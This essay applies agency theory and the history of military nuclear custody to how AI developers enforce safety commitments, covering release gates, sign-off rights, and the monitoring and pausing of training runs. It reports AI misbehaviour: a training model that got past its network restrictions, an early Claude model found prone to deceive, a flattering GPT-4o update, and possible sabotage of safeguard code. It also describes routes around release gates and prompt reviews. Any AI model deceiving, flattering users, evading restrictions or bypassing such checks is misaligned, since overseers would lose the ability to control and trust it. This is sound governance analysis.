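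The gain *g* from skipping the review includes more than saved time. An engineer who holds a launch to obey the safety rule may annoy the manager who decides their bonus. Executives can therefore make compliance more likely without extra monitoring by telling managers that a launch delayed for review won't count against the team. This works only if the managers believe it, but it takes very little effort compared with an audit.

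Culture can also affect *g*. *Principled Agents* (2017), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, adds the culture of each armed service to agency theory. An engineer who believes in the review gains less by skipping it, so a smaller threat is enough. Janowitz's education programme can therefore help even if Feaver is right about incentives. However, Feaver and Kohn (2021) write in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* that senior officers support civilian control but have thought little about how it works. Engineers who endorse the safety framework may likewise never have considered what they would do if half the tests were missing.

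The condition assumes that the engineer knows the rule applies. Someone who honestly regards a new model as a minor update isn't weighing the chance of being caught against the delay of complying, so a bigger penalty won't change what they do.

### Who kept the bomb

Armed forces have tried several ways of giving a second party some hold over the people with the weapons.

| Arrangement | What the second party held | Could the operators proceed without it? | Nearest counterpart at an AI developer |
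|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian custody of US nuclear weapons | Legal possession | Not until a transfer | A separate team that holds the model or its release tools |
| Code locks | A number | Not if the code was held elsewhere | A technical release gate |
| Two-person rule | A second key, or a second pair of eyes | No | Approval by a fellow engineer |
| Soviet commissars | A countersignature | Not lawfully | A sign-off right for policy staff |
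| Military legal advisers | A right to advise | Yes | Policy staff as they mostly are now |

Congress first tried to divide authority over nuclear weapons through custody. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for developing, making and keeping the weapons, and let the president transfer them to the armed services. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes the long dispute that followed. The department was a party to that dispute, which is a reason for some caution about its account of the commission's motives, but the history records weaknesses on both sides.

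The armed services argued for unity of command. In a memorandum drafted by General Kenneth Nichols in 1948, they said authority should run "straight and clean" from the president to the units that would fight. They warned that when two masters control one function, people can fail to act because they are confused about who must do what. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, answered that atomic weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain. Truman sided with the civilians that summer. His reasons included public policy and the close connection between custody and weapons research.

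At that point the civilians had both the legal right and the better technical knowledge, but they soon lost their technical lead. By 1950 the military had about 1,500 trained people, who inspected and maintained the stockpile under the commission's supervision. One storage site had 11 commission staff and about 500 military personnel. The commission could not have done the work alone and had no plan to become able to. In 1951 at least one of its members thought civilian custody was "an empty concept".

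The weapons then moved to the military in stages. After the Korean War began, Truman let the military store non-nuclear parts abroad, and in 1951 he approved the first transfer of nuclear components. When the commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, somehow found out about the request and called the White House, he learned that Truman had already decided. By the end of February 1959, Dwight Eisenhower had ordered the transfer of all weapons that had been dispersed to the forces, which left the commission with a reserve. The military received that reserve in 1966–67.

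Until 1960, certain military commanders could trigger the automatic transfer of even the reserve by declaring a defence emergency. Civilian custody therefore lasted only until one of the people it restrained decided that the situation was urgent. A new agreement that March required an order from the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority, accompanied by a code word that the commission and the Defense Department had chosen together.

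Truman and Eisenhower ordered the transfers themselves, and under rules that Truman approved in 1952, the military still needed presidential authority to use the weapons. ACCORD's *Agency Theory* summarizes Michael Desch's 1999 book, which argued that civilian control is weakest when the outside threat is lowest. The custody dispute is compatible with his view, since weapons left civilian hands because of the Korean War, but a civilian ordered the move. Similarly, a policy team might not need possession of a model if someone above the engineers kept the authority to approve its release, and if the engineers could not release it without that approval.

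A small group can hold such a permission if it controls an object the larger group needs. In the 1960s the Army National Guard, which belonged to the states, operated many of the air defence sites in the United States that had nuclear-armed missiles. About six regular soldiers at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead. They had firmer control over the weapons than the commission's 11 staff had over the 500 people who did all the practical work. But separate custodians cost money, and in 1969 the Joint Chiefs estimated that handing custody to the Guard's own technicians would save about $2.2 million.

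### Locks and second keys

Allied aircraft posed a particular problem for guards. Under plans for the North Atlantic alliance (NATO), allied pilots would stand ready with American bombs while an American custodian kept formal control. According to the Department of Defense, Chet Holifield, acting chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee, accepted in 1960 that one could make a case for this while the plane was on the ground, but not after "the wheels are up". The Pentagon had not allowed such a plane to take off with a bomb, but if it had, a guard on the runway could not have stopped the pilot from using it.

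A lock stays on a weapon wherever the weapon is sent. In June 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered locking devices for all American nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962) contains his order and a supporting memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Some weapons would get an electromechanical lock that needed a numerical code, and others a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. In his 2004 slides, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin gives control over allies as the original motive and also lists rogue American troops and terrorists as threats.

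Wiesner distinguished four things a lock might do: stop one deranged individual, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorized use by troops in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. He expected the available equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against the individual and to deter the troops. He thought protection against theft needed more development, and he left the legal question aside. Anyone who proposes a technical gate at an AI developer should be equally specific about what it can do, because a gate that stops a careless engineer may not stop a determined executive.

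The Joint Chiefs had objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Wiesner replied that any level of command could hold the code. If circumstances demanded it, headquarters could give the code to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would be as ready as before. This answered the objection, but it also meant that how much control the device gave the president depended on who had the code. When a developer announces that its release system requires an approval, outsiders should ask who can enter that approval and whether the launch team already has the code.

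Unlike monitoring, a lock doesn't need to change the engineer's estimate of *p* or *L*, because the engineer can't easily skip the step. Whether someone tries to pick the lock or persuade the holder of the code still depends on the risk of detection and punishment.

The two-person rule guards against one person's malice, error or breakdown. American forces forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Two authorized people must be present, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the control centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

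A two-person rule doesn't guard against an order from someone who commands both people. Anthropic's plan to require more than one person's authorization for access to model weights has the same strength and limit. In the Thursday case, requiring a second engineer to approve the release would probably delay it by a few minutes, because the second engineer has the same manager and wants the same launch. The rule would begin to divide authority only if the second approver came from outside that manager's team.

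### Commissars and the cost of two commanders

The Soviet army gave outsiders about as much formal power over experts as any organization has. In 1918 the Bolsheviks needed trained officers and had to take many from the old imperial army, which they had good reason to distrust. Leon Trotsky put a political commissar beside each commander, and an order was valid only with both signatures.

Trotsky's instructions gave commissars only a narrow veto over officers' orders. A commissar's signature on an operational order meant that he saw no counter-revolutionary motive behind it. If he thought the plan was bad, he could report this to his superiors but could not delay the order. The veto therefore covered the officer's loyalty, which the commissar was there to judge, and left tactics to the officer. A boundary like this is hard to enforce during a battle, when a frightened commissar may easily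 mistake a retreat for treason.

The Soviet leadership dropped dual command more than once. From the mid-1920s it gradually gave sole command to officers it trusted, many of whom had joined the Communist Party. Joseph Stalin brought the commissars back in 1937, during his purge of the army, and removed their share of command in August 1940, after heavy losses in the war against Finland. He restored dual command when Germany invaded in 1941 and abolished it again in October 1942. Requiring two signatures slowed decisions and let the commander and commissar blame each other when an operation failed. After the 1942 change, the political officer served as the commander's deputy and could still report through the party, but could no longer block an order.

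Historians can't easily separate the damage done by dual command from the damage done by the purge, which removed thousands of experienced officers in the same years. China's army still pairs commanders with political commissars, so an army can operate this way. But the Soviet dates fit a pattern in which Stalin wanted countersignatures when he feared his officers and gave them up when he needed those officers to win. A chief executive who grants policy staff a veto after an embarrassing incident may likewise want to drop it once a competitor is ahead.

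The commissars also show the risk of making sign-off rights too broad. A policy employee who had to sign every change to a model would delay hundreds of harmless ones and would soon be signing without reading. Civilian industries have developed narrower sign-off rights, which are better examples for an AI developer than the Red Army's arrangements.

### Lawyers who cannot say no

Military legal advisers are the closest match to policy staff as most AI developers now use them. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to make legal advisers available to commanders. The United States never ratified the treaty, but military lawyers still advise its commanders and review their operational plans. A lawyer who thinks a strike would be unlawful can object and can raise the matter with the lawyer at the next headquarters up,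 but cannot stop the strike, because the decision is the commander's.

Commanders have reason to listen because the advice is about law. If a commander orders an unlawful strike after a warning, a prosecutor can use the warning as evidence. In the condition above, the lawyer's note raises *p* because it leaves a record, and it raises *L* because the commander can no longer plead ignorance. How much it raises them is less certain, since prosecutions of senior commanders are rare. A policy employee's memo about a voluntary commitment gives a product manager much less reason to listen, because ignoring it only goes against a colleague's advice and may bring no formal penalty.

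Lawyers also tend to see plans while they are still easy to change, which probably helps them more than a last-minute veto would. The policy employee in the Thursday case learned of the launch after the product manager had promised it to customers, when acting on any objection was bound to be difficult.

American law forbids officials to interfere with the advice of the military services' top lawyers, but it doesn't protect the lawyers' jobs in the same way. In February 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have similarly insecure positions, because leadership appoints them for a year at a time.

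### How far the comparison goes

Some writers on AI have made military comparisons, mostly about states rather than the inside of a company. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that officials and experts regularly compare the arrival of superintelligent AI to that of the atomic bomb, and questions how appropriate the analogy is. A nuclear weapon's lock can stay shut for decades because nobody wants to use the weapon on an ordinary day, but a developer's release gate has to open every few weeks, and people who open it that often will look for ways to make opening it easier.

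A War on the Rocks article (2025) argues for military-grade security around high-risk models. It also describes the opposing view that developers need no onerous rules because they already want to avoid a catastrophe. In agency terms, this view holds that *g* is small, since the company would suffer from the harm too. That may be true of the company over ten years, but it is much less true of a product manager facing an imminent launch. The article also considers a compromise from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would require developers to disclose their safety evaluations and plans. Disclosure would raise the chance of detection, but by itself it would add no penalty.

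Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to them. Even dictators depend on these people, who can refuse orders, and this spreads power through society. The same could happen on a small scale at a developer. If AI systems did the deployment engineers' work, there might be no engineer left to refuse a reckless launch. This danger of too much obedience is a useful correction to Feaver's theory, in which obedience to the principal is the goal. An engineer who does whatever the chief executive wants meets that goal, but the written commitment then has no force if the chief executive wants to break it.

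The biggest flaw in the analogy is that policy staff cannot claim to act for the voters, as a defence minister can. They are the engineers' colleagues rather than their superiors, and can claim only that the company made a promise. The chief executive is a closer match for the civilian principal, with policy staff advising and monitoring on the chief executive's behalf. Policy staff should therefore expect about as much influence as a military lawyer has, unless the chief executive gives them something like the arming plug.

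Military law has no counterpart in a company either. A soldier who disobeys a lawful order can go to prison, whereas a developer can normally do no worse than dismiss an engineer, and a good AI engineer will find another job quickly. This keeps *L* low. The freedom to leave also gives engineers power as a group. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft, and he was back within days. Brooks cites a survey in which more than a third of officers did not think mass resignations over policy would be a crisis in civil-military relations. OpenAI's directors probably did see the threatened resignations as a crisis, because they had the legal right to choose the chief executive but could not make their choice hold.

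A chief executive commands both the policy staff and the engineers, much as Truman commanded both the Atomic Energy Commission and the armed services. The civilian commission kept custody of the weapons for as long as Truman wanted it to. Policy staff can likewise restrain engineers by holding custody, a code or the power to countersign, but the chief executive can take any of these back.

Agency theory still applies to the chief executive, who is also an agent. Air University describes civilian control as nested delegation, in which the public delegates to a government and the government to its military. At a developer, the board delegates to the chief executive, who delegates to managers and engineers. If the chief executive approves the Thursday launch with half the tests missing, *p* is the chance that the board finds out, and *L* is what the directors are prepared to do about it.

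## Turning a commitment into checks in training and release

A board has to recognize a breach before it can penalize one, and the wording of many safety commitments makes that hard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bars the company from deploying a model with High capability in a listed area until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't define "sufficiently". A deployment engineer can't build a check from this clause, because it doesn't specify which file to test, what score to reach or whose decision to wait for.

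### Rewriting one clause

OpenAI's procedure partly turns its commitments into checks. For each planned deployment, staff identify how the harm could occur, choose safeguards against each route, decide how to measure each safeguard, and set an "efficacy threshold", or pass mark, for it. The results go into the Safeguards Report. The framework contains no pass marks, and OpenAI warns that its examples of safeguards and tests are not a definitive checklist.

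Suppose the Thursday model has High capability in biology and chemistry and uses ten filters to block dangerous requests. The right-hand column below shows OpenAI's clause turned into a rule for that launch, with invented numbers and job titles.

| Part of the rule | OpenAI's framework | A version an engineer can carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Deployment of a covered model with High capability | Any request to offer this model to customers, or to change its weights, instructions or filters afterwards |
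| Model version | The "covered system" | The exact weights, instructions and filter settings, each identified by a hash |
| Evidence | A Safeguards Report with details of efficacy | A test record for each of the ten filters, made on that version |
| Pass mark | Risk "sufficiently" minimized | Each filter blocks all of 299 dangerous requests |
| Owner | SAG assesses, CEO or delegate decides | A named safety researcher signs the record, or a named deputy |
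| Deadline | Before deployment | Two working days before launch |
| If nobody answers | Leadership can decide without the SAG | The model doesn't ship, and the question goes to the CEO |

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one number in a model's file produces a different hash, so two people can compare hashes to quickly tell whether they are talking about the same model.

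The pass mark of 299 comes from a short calculation. If a filter misses a fraction *m* of dangerous requests, the chance that it blocks *n* of them in a row is

*(1 − m)ⁿ*

A filter that misses 1 request in 100 would get through 150 test requests without a miss about 22% of the time, so a test of that size is too small to rely on. With 299 requests, the chance falls just below 5%. Catching all 299 is therefore reasonable evidence that the filter misses less than 1% of requests, provided the test requests resemble those an attacker would send.

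Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because an attacker who can keep trying has an even chance of getting past such a filter after about 70 attempts. That pass mark makes sense only if the developer also bans accounts that try repeatedly. OpenAI's list of possible tests accounts for repeated attempts by including how much effort expert testers need for each success and how quickly staff fix a newly discovered way around a safeguard.

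Applying the rewritten rule still takes judgement, but people exercise most of it earlier. The safety researchers choose the 299 requests, and an easy set would make a weak filter look good. The SAG decides whether the model has High capability, which OpenAI treats as a holistic judgement informed by test scores. It also assesses whether ten passing filters together reduce the risk enough, and the CEO can reject its assessment. But the researchers and the SAG settled whether five tested filters would be enough weeks earlier, when no customer was waiting, so nobody has to decide that on Tuesday afternoon.

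OpenAI has a decent reason to keep numbers out of a public framework. Attack methods change quickly, and a figure from April 2025 could be useless by now. Engineers who know the exact test requests can also tune the filters to block those and little else. A developer can address both problems by keeping the public clause general, putting the numbers in an internal procedure that safety researchers can revise between launches, and hiding the test requests from the team that builds the filters.

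The rule for when a reviewer does not respond needs the most care. Under OpenAI's framework, a late reviewer need not delay a launch. Without a fallback, the rewritten rule would let a late reviewer hold up the launch indefinitely, a veto that nobody meant to grant. The rule therefore names a deputy and sends unanswered questions to the CEO, who can still allow the launch but must sign a waiver recording permission to depart from the rule in that one case.

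### How a release gate works

Engineers can forget a written rule or remember it too late. A release gate builds the rule into the software they use to ship. Software companies have long used these gates to catch bugs, and AI developers can also use them to check that a release meets a safety commitment.

The engineer first proposes a change in the company's code repository, which holds the programs, settings and a pointer to the weights that the service should load. The repository blocks the change until the files' listed owners approve it. The engineer can't bypass this approval by copying new weights onto the servers, because only the release program has permission to do that. The program hashes the weights, instructions and filter settings, then looks for an evaluation record with matching hashes and a pass for all ten filters. If it finds one, it releases the model to perhaps 1% of users.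 Monitors compare errors, complaints and blocked requests with those of the previous version, and the program widens the release in steps. The old version stays ready so that the on-call engineer can switch back.

OpenAI requires several of these parts for models with High capability, though it lists them as security controls. Staff must authorize, document, test and approve each change before deployment. Changes to critical infrastructure need more than one approver, and the company must be able to return to an earlier state. The Safeguards Report has to match each route to severe harm with the relevant security controls and safeguards, but the framework does not make approval of a change depend on the report's test results. An engineer could probably satisfy all these controls and still release a model with five untested filters.

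Staged release is good at catching faults that many users notice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Complaints spread within days, and OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old version. The Thursday rule concerns a much rarer event. If one user in a million gets help with a pathogen, a trial on 1% of users will probably miss it, and the user will still have the instructions after the model is rolled back. For risks like this, developers have to rely mostly on tests before release.

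### Version A and version B

Now suppose the researchers did test all ten filters, but on a copy of the model saved on Monday. Training continued for three more days, and the engineer shipped the resulting model on Thursday. Everyone involved could honestly report that the model had passed its tests, even though customers received a later version than the one tested.

OpenAI's framework might not require a new review of B, but each of the relevant tests depends on facts about B that nobody has measured. The framework covers incremental updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Under a footnote, fine-tuned descendants of a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures unless staff have reason to believe capability has risen significantly. For a model already above the threshold, the existing Safeguards Report may be enough if it addresses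 the new version's risks.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators, seems stricter. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if later training changes the model's capabilities. The engineer still has to test B to find out whether three days of training did that.

Small amounts of training can undo safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with as few as ten hostile examples, and found that even harmless training data could weaken it. A short training period is therefore a poor reason to skip the tests, although these results don't show that B is dangerous, since a developer's ordinary training isn't an attack.

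In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, rather than on the final model. A former member of its technical staff called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were basically identical to the models it launched. That may be true, but a developer could compare the two versions and publish the result.

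Testing early can also improve the final model, because engineers have time to fix the problems they find. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, even internally, because of its tendency to deceive. Anthropic later released a revised version and said it had largely fixed the problems. Confirming that such fixes worked requires testing the revised model.

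Under the gate described above, the release program blocks B because its hash matches no evaluation record. The engineer can ship A, have B tested, or ask an authorized person to record why A's results still apply. Repeating every test after every change would be slow, so the developer should decide in advance which tests each type of change requires. For example, new weights might need all ten filter tests again, while a reworded instruction might need a short automated run.

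Capability tests make it harder to match the tested version to the released one. OpenAI runs them on a version that almost never refuses, which may be a separate variant, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Customers don't receive that variant, so the evaluation record should contain the hashes of both versions and a description of how engineers made one from the other. The filter tests have to run on the version that ships.

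### Getting around the gate

Whoever maintains a release gate can usually bypass it. An administrator may be able to add themselves to the list of approvers, make a required check optional, use the release program's credentials, or write a pass into the evaluation records. These powers have legitimate uses. Most gates need an emergency route so that an on-call engineer can repair a failed service at night without waiting for approvals, but the same route can be used to skip the checks on a model that is behind schedule.

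Developers can limit this by separating duties. No one should be able to both edit the gate's rules and release models, and only the safety researchers should be able to write evaluation records. OpenAI includes separation of duties and regular access reviews among its controls for High models. As with the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, the separation is weak if one manager can give orders to everyone involved. It is also hard to maintain at a small developer, where only two or three people may understand the release system and they often cover for one another.

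Emergency access needs its own limits. It can expire after an hour, and the system can alert someone outside the launch team as soon as an engineer uses it and record every command in a log that the engineer can't alter. An engineer can still misuse the access, but the chance of detection, *p*, becomes very high, particularly if auditors later sample the log. The penalty, *L*, still depends on how the person who gets the alert responds.

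### Changes to Grok's instructions

A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its weights stay the same, for example when developers change its system prompt, the written instructions it receives before the user's message. In 2025 xAI had repeated trouble with changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

In February, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The company reversed it.

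On 14 May, someone changed the prompt of xAI's Grok bot on the social network X, and the bot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said the change was unauthorized and had circumvented its code review process for prompts. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

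By promising to add checks, xAI in effect admitted that employees could get around the review. It probably had a log, since it could give the time of the change almost to the minute. A log helps identify who made a change, but it doesn't stop an unreviewed prompt from reaching users.

On 7 and 8 July, less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI attributed this to an update, active for 16 hours, to code separate from the underlying language model. It said old instructions in that code, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, had led the bot to echo extremist posts. xAI removed the code, said it had restructured the system, and promised to publish the new prompt.

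xAI's explanation in July didn't accuse anyone of evading review. Either the checks promised in May let the update through, or they didn't cover the code that contained it. Outsiders can't tell which, and all of these explanations come from xAI itself. But a gate that checked only the hash of Grok's weights would have missed all three changes, which is why the Thursday rule also covers instructions and filter settings.

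### Training and internal use

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a check at public release comes too late for some risks. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that governance of the most advanced models' internal use "appears absent". They proposed that each developer set up a dedicated team and an oversight board for internal use. Their description was a little harsh on OpenAI, whose April 2025 framework covered significant agents that only its own staff used, and required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability.

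OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited staff use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that its evaluations before deployment hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. Checking that the model version matched its test record wouldn't have prevented these failures, because the tests didn't look for them.

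If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes this as a commitment to pause and reports that in August OpenAI paused parts of its development for safety reasons for the first time.

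The pause was only partial. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" for its Astra model. On 18 August it said that some Astra training and evaluations met its new security requirements, while many other workloads remained paused. Whether the continued work was consistent with the framework depends on how one reads the framework. A model that might be Critical hasn't necessarily reached the threshold. The framework also requires OpenAI to have "specified" the controls, which is easier than having them in place, though the August rules did require paused workloads to meet the new controls before they resumed.

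Those rules limited what engineers could do, even when they faced a deadline. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff would be unable to proceed with their workloads until the requirements were met.

By November, OpenAI also required safety reviews between stages. The review before internal use is important because engineers may assume a model is safe to try while it is still internal, even though its access expands greatly at that stage. During research, the model has no live internet access. Once staff are using it for practical work, they can connect it to the internet, the messaging service Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, as IT之家 reported.

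OpenAI is introducing safety cases for training runs. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a run's risks. The company's September guidelines call for a safety case before a run starts or continues, but they don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. The case covers training for aligned behaviour, containment and monitoring. A colleague looks for weaknesses in it and independently assesses the risk in an objection report, which the training team must answer. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is to activate a plan for pausing every affected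 run.

The guidelines also make the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case, and they make safety part of performance reviews. In agency terms, this raises *L* for the manager who most wants the run to continue. The guidelines are much closer to a usable rule than "sufficiently minimize" is, because they specify a trigger, evidence, an owner and a way to stop, though reviewers must still judge what counts as a pass.

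OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice in September. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Each job gets an identification number from Control Room, OpenAI's system for stopping research work, and the servers that run the models check that number before producing output. If Control Room refuses a number to any job without an approved case, OpenAI turned its guideline into an enforced requirement within about six weeks. If researchers can enter the reference of an old case, the requirement is much weaker, and the version problem returns.

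OpenAI put the check in its central servers because researchers' own programs are scattered and change often. This also means the researcher who wants a run to continue doesn't maintain the control that can end it. If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reported that this already applied to frontier research and would extend to other research within days. OpenAI also searches continuously for models running outside the system, which is sensible because many people there know how to start one.

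### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes to clear a serious alert or pause the work. The 30 minutes start when the alert goes out, and the company aims to send it within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. Control Room now adds at most 35 seconds, so if staff don't clear the alert, the work should stop within about an hour of detection.

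The strength of this rule is that nobody has to prove danger to pause a run. The people who want the run to continue have to show that the alert was wrong. The rule's weakness in August was that people still had to carry out the pause.

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got past its network restrictions. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reported that a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but staff didn't shut the run down by hand until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the run hadn't stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

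If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. A faster switch would have saved very little of that time, because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. Staff had apparently expected the system to act, and when it didn't, some seem to have taken this as a sign the run could continue.

The guidelines that OpenAI published eight days later call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That would help if the person on call were asleep, but it might not have helped on 20 September, when someone acknowledged the alert. A stronger rule would stop the run after 30 minutes unless a named person had recorded why the alert was false. Opening the alert or promising to look into it wouldn't be enough to keep the run going.

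OpenAI may have moved in this direction. The Insider reported that the monitor, which is an AI model, can send Control Room the command to stop a run. When it does, nobody has to decide under pressure, although someone has to set the threshold beforehand. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how often it uses Control Room to end jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alerts. If false alerts halt expensive work every day, staff will press for a higher threshold or learn to clear alerts without reading them closely.

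Monitoring also uses compute. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors (inference is running a model to produce output). If that inference makes up half of a training run's compute, monitoring adds about 10% to the run. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI didn't say what share of its total compute it monitors. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out how much compute monitoring adds overall.

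For a researcher with a fixed allocation, monitoring uses 20 of every 120 units of compute, leaving 100 for model output. Turning monitoring off could free those 20 units for the model on every run. This is *g* in the agency condition, the gain from breaking the rule. The research team therefore shouldn't control the monitoring switch.

### When AI agents write the code

The agency condition assumes an engineer who cares about a penalty. But Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May.

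A manager can't threaten an AI agent's bonus or career, because it has neither. Training may make the agent follow the safety rules, and written instructions may help, but both are closer to the shared values that Huntington distrusted than to a penalty. Developers can more reliably limit the agent's permissions. For example, a developer can let an agent propose a change to a filter but prevent it from approving the change, editing the release gate or writing an evaluation record. A check that runs on central servers, like Control Room's, works the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the job.

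The developer also needs a person who answers for the agent's work. It can run each agent under a named engineer's account and require a different person to approve changes to weights, prompts, filters or the gate. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for that person because it is likely to miss the same mistakes. OpenAI's framework includes, as a research concern, the possibility that a model might sabotage safeguards by planting weaknesses in their code. If that could happen, letting agents approve each other's work would be especially risky for the release gate's code.

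Human approval takes time, and agents produce a lot of code. If Anthropic's engineers wrote as much code as before and Claude's code were added to it, reviewers would have five times as much to read and would soon approve most of it after a glance. Requiring human review only for changes that affect safety would make the load more manageable, but someone has to decide which changes those are, and they may be outside the model itself. The July update to Grok was in code that xAI described as separate from the model.

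In the Thursday case, an agent might assemble the release on Wednesday night and submit it under the deployment engineer's account. The safety rule would still bind the engineer, who would be accountable for a release they hadn't put together. To comply, the engineer would need time to review the agent's work and permission to stop the release. If the manager has allowed ten minutes for the review, the engineer will probably approve the release and hope the gate catches anything serious.

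## Giving someone the right to refuse sign-off

The release gate in the Thursday case checks ten test records and then opens. A safety researcher signs each record, but the signature certifies only that one filter passed on one version of the model. If all ten filters pass, the gate will open even if the researcher thinks the launch is a mistake, perhaps because a large customer plans to use the model in a way that none of the tests covered. If a developer wants a person's judgement to count here, it has to give someone the right to refuse sign-off, and decide how far that right extends and how to protect the person who holds it.

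### What the holder can do

A right to delay falls between an advisory right and a right to refuse. Its holder can stop the launch, but only for a set period. A refusal has no end date, so the launch waits until the holder relents or someone with more authority overrules them.

Developers' frameworks contain a lot about advice and approval but little about delay, although a delay would settle many disputes. The safety researchers in the Thursday case want the launch delayed until Monday, not cancelled. A right to hold any launch once, for up to five working days, would give them the time they need, and an executive could grant it without fearing that one stubborn reviewer would block a product permanently. The right to delay would not be enough if the last five filters failed on Monday and the product manager still wanted to ship.

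OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee seems to have used something like this. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" and had met no pushback. He said its questions, or its requests for data before a final review, had delayed a model on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The delays that followed questions suggest that when a launch must wait for someone's review, that person can delay it just by asking for more information. But the committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help them decide what to ask.

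### How many holders, and over what

The number of people who can refuse sign-off matters less than the rule for combining their answers. Suppose three reviewers each independently catch 60% of dangerous launches and wrongly object to 5% of safe ones. If any one of them can refuse, they stop about 94% of dangerous launches (1 − 0.4³) but also block about 14% of safe ones (1 − 0.95³). If all three must agree to refuse, they almost never block a safe launch, but they stop only about 22% of dangerous ones (0.6³).

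These figures are invented, and they assume the reviewers judge independently. Three people who read the same report by the same researchers will tend to miss the same things. A second person with the right to refuse therefore helps most when they have different evidence or a different boss. OpenAI's training guidelines let any one of several senior reviewers veto a run. That is the stricter of the two rules, but the reviewers all start from the same safety case.

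The right also has to cover the correct decisions. The rewritten Thursday rule already applies to changes to weights, instructions and filters, and it should also apply when a model is released to a new group of users. The grounds for refusal need a limit. Trotsky's commissars could withhold a signature over an officer's loyalty but not over his tactics, and someone with the right to refuse sign-off over severe risks shouldn't be able to stop a launch because they dislike the price.

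### Silence, appeals and the holder's own job

If the person with the right to refuse sign-off doesn't respond, the model should not ship, just as it doesn't ship when a test record is missing. This is because people outside the review can't tell an unfinished review from one that found nothing.

A product manager who thinks a refusal is wrong needs someone to appeal to. The chief executive is the obvious choice and can answer within the hour, but may have promised the launch date. A board committee is under less pressure from the deadline but takes longer to answer. Whoever hears the appeal should at least not be the person whose decision was refused sign-off.

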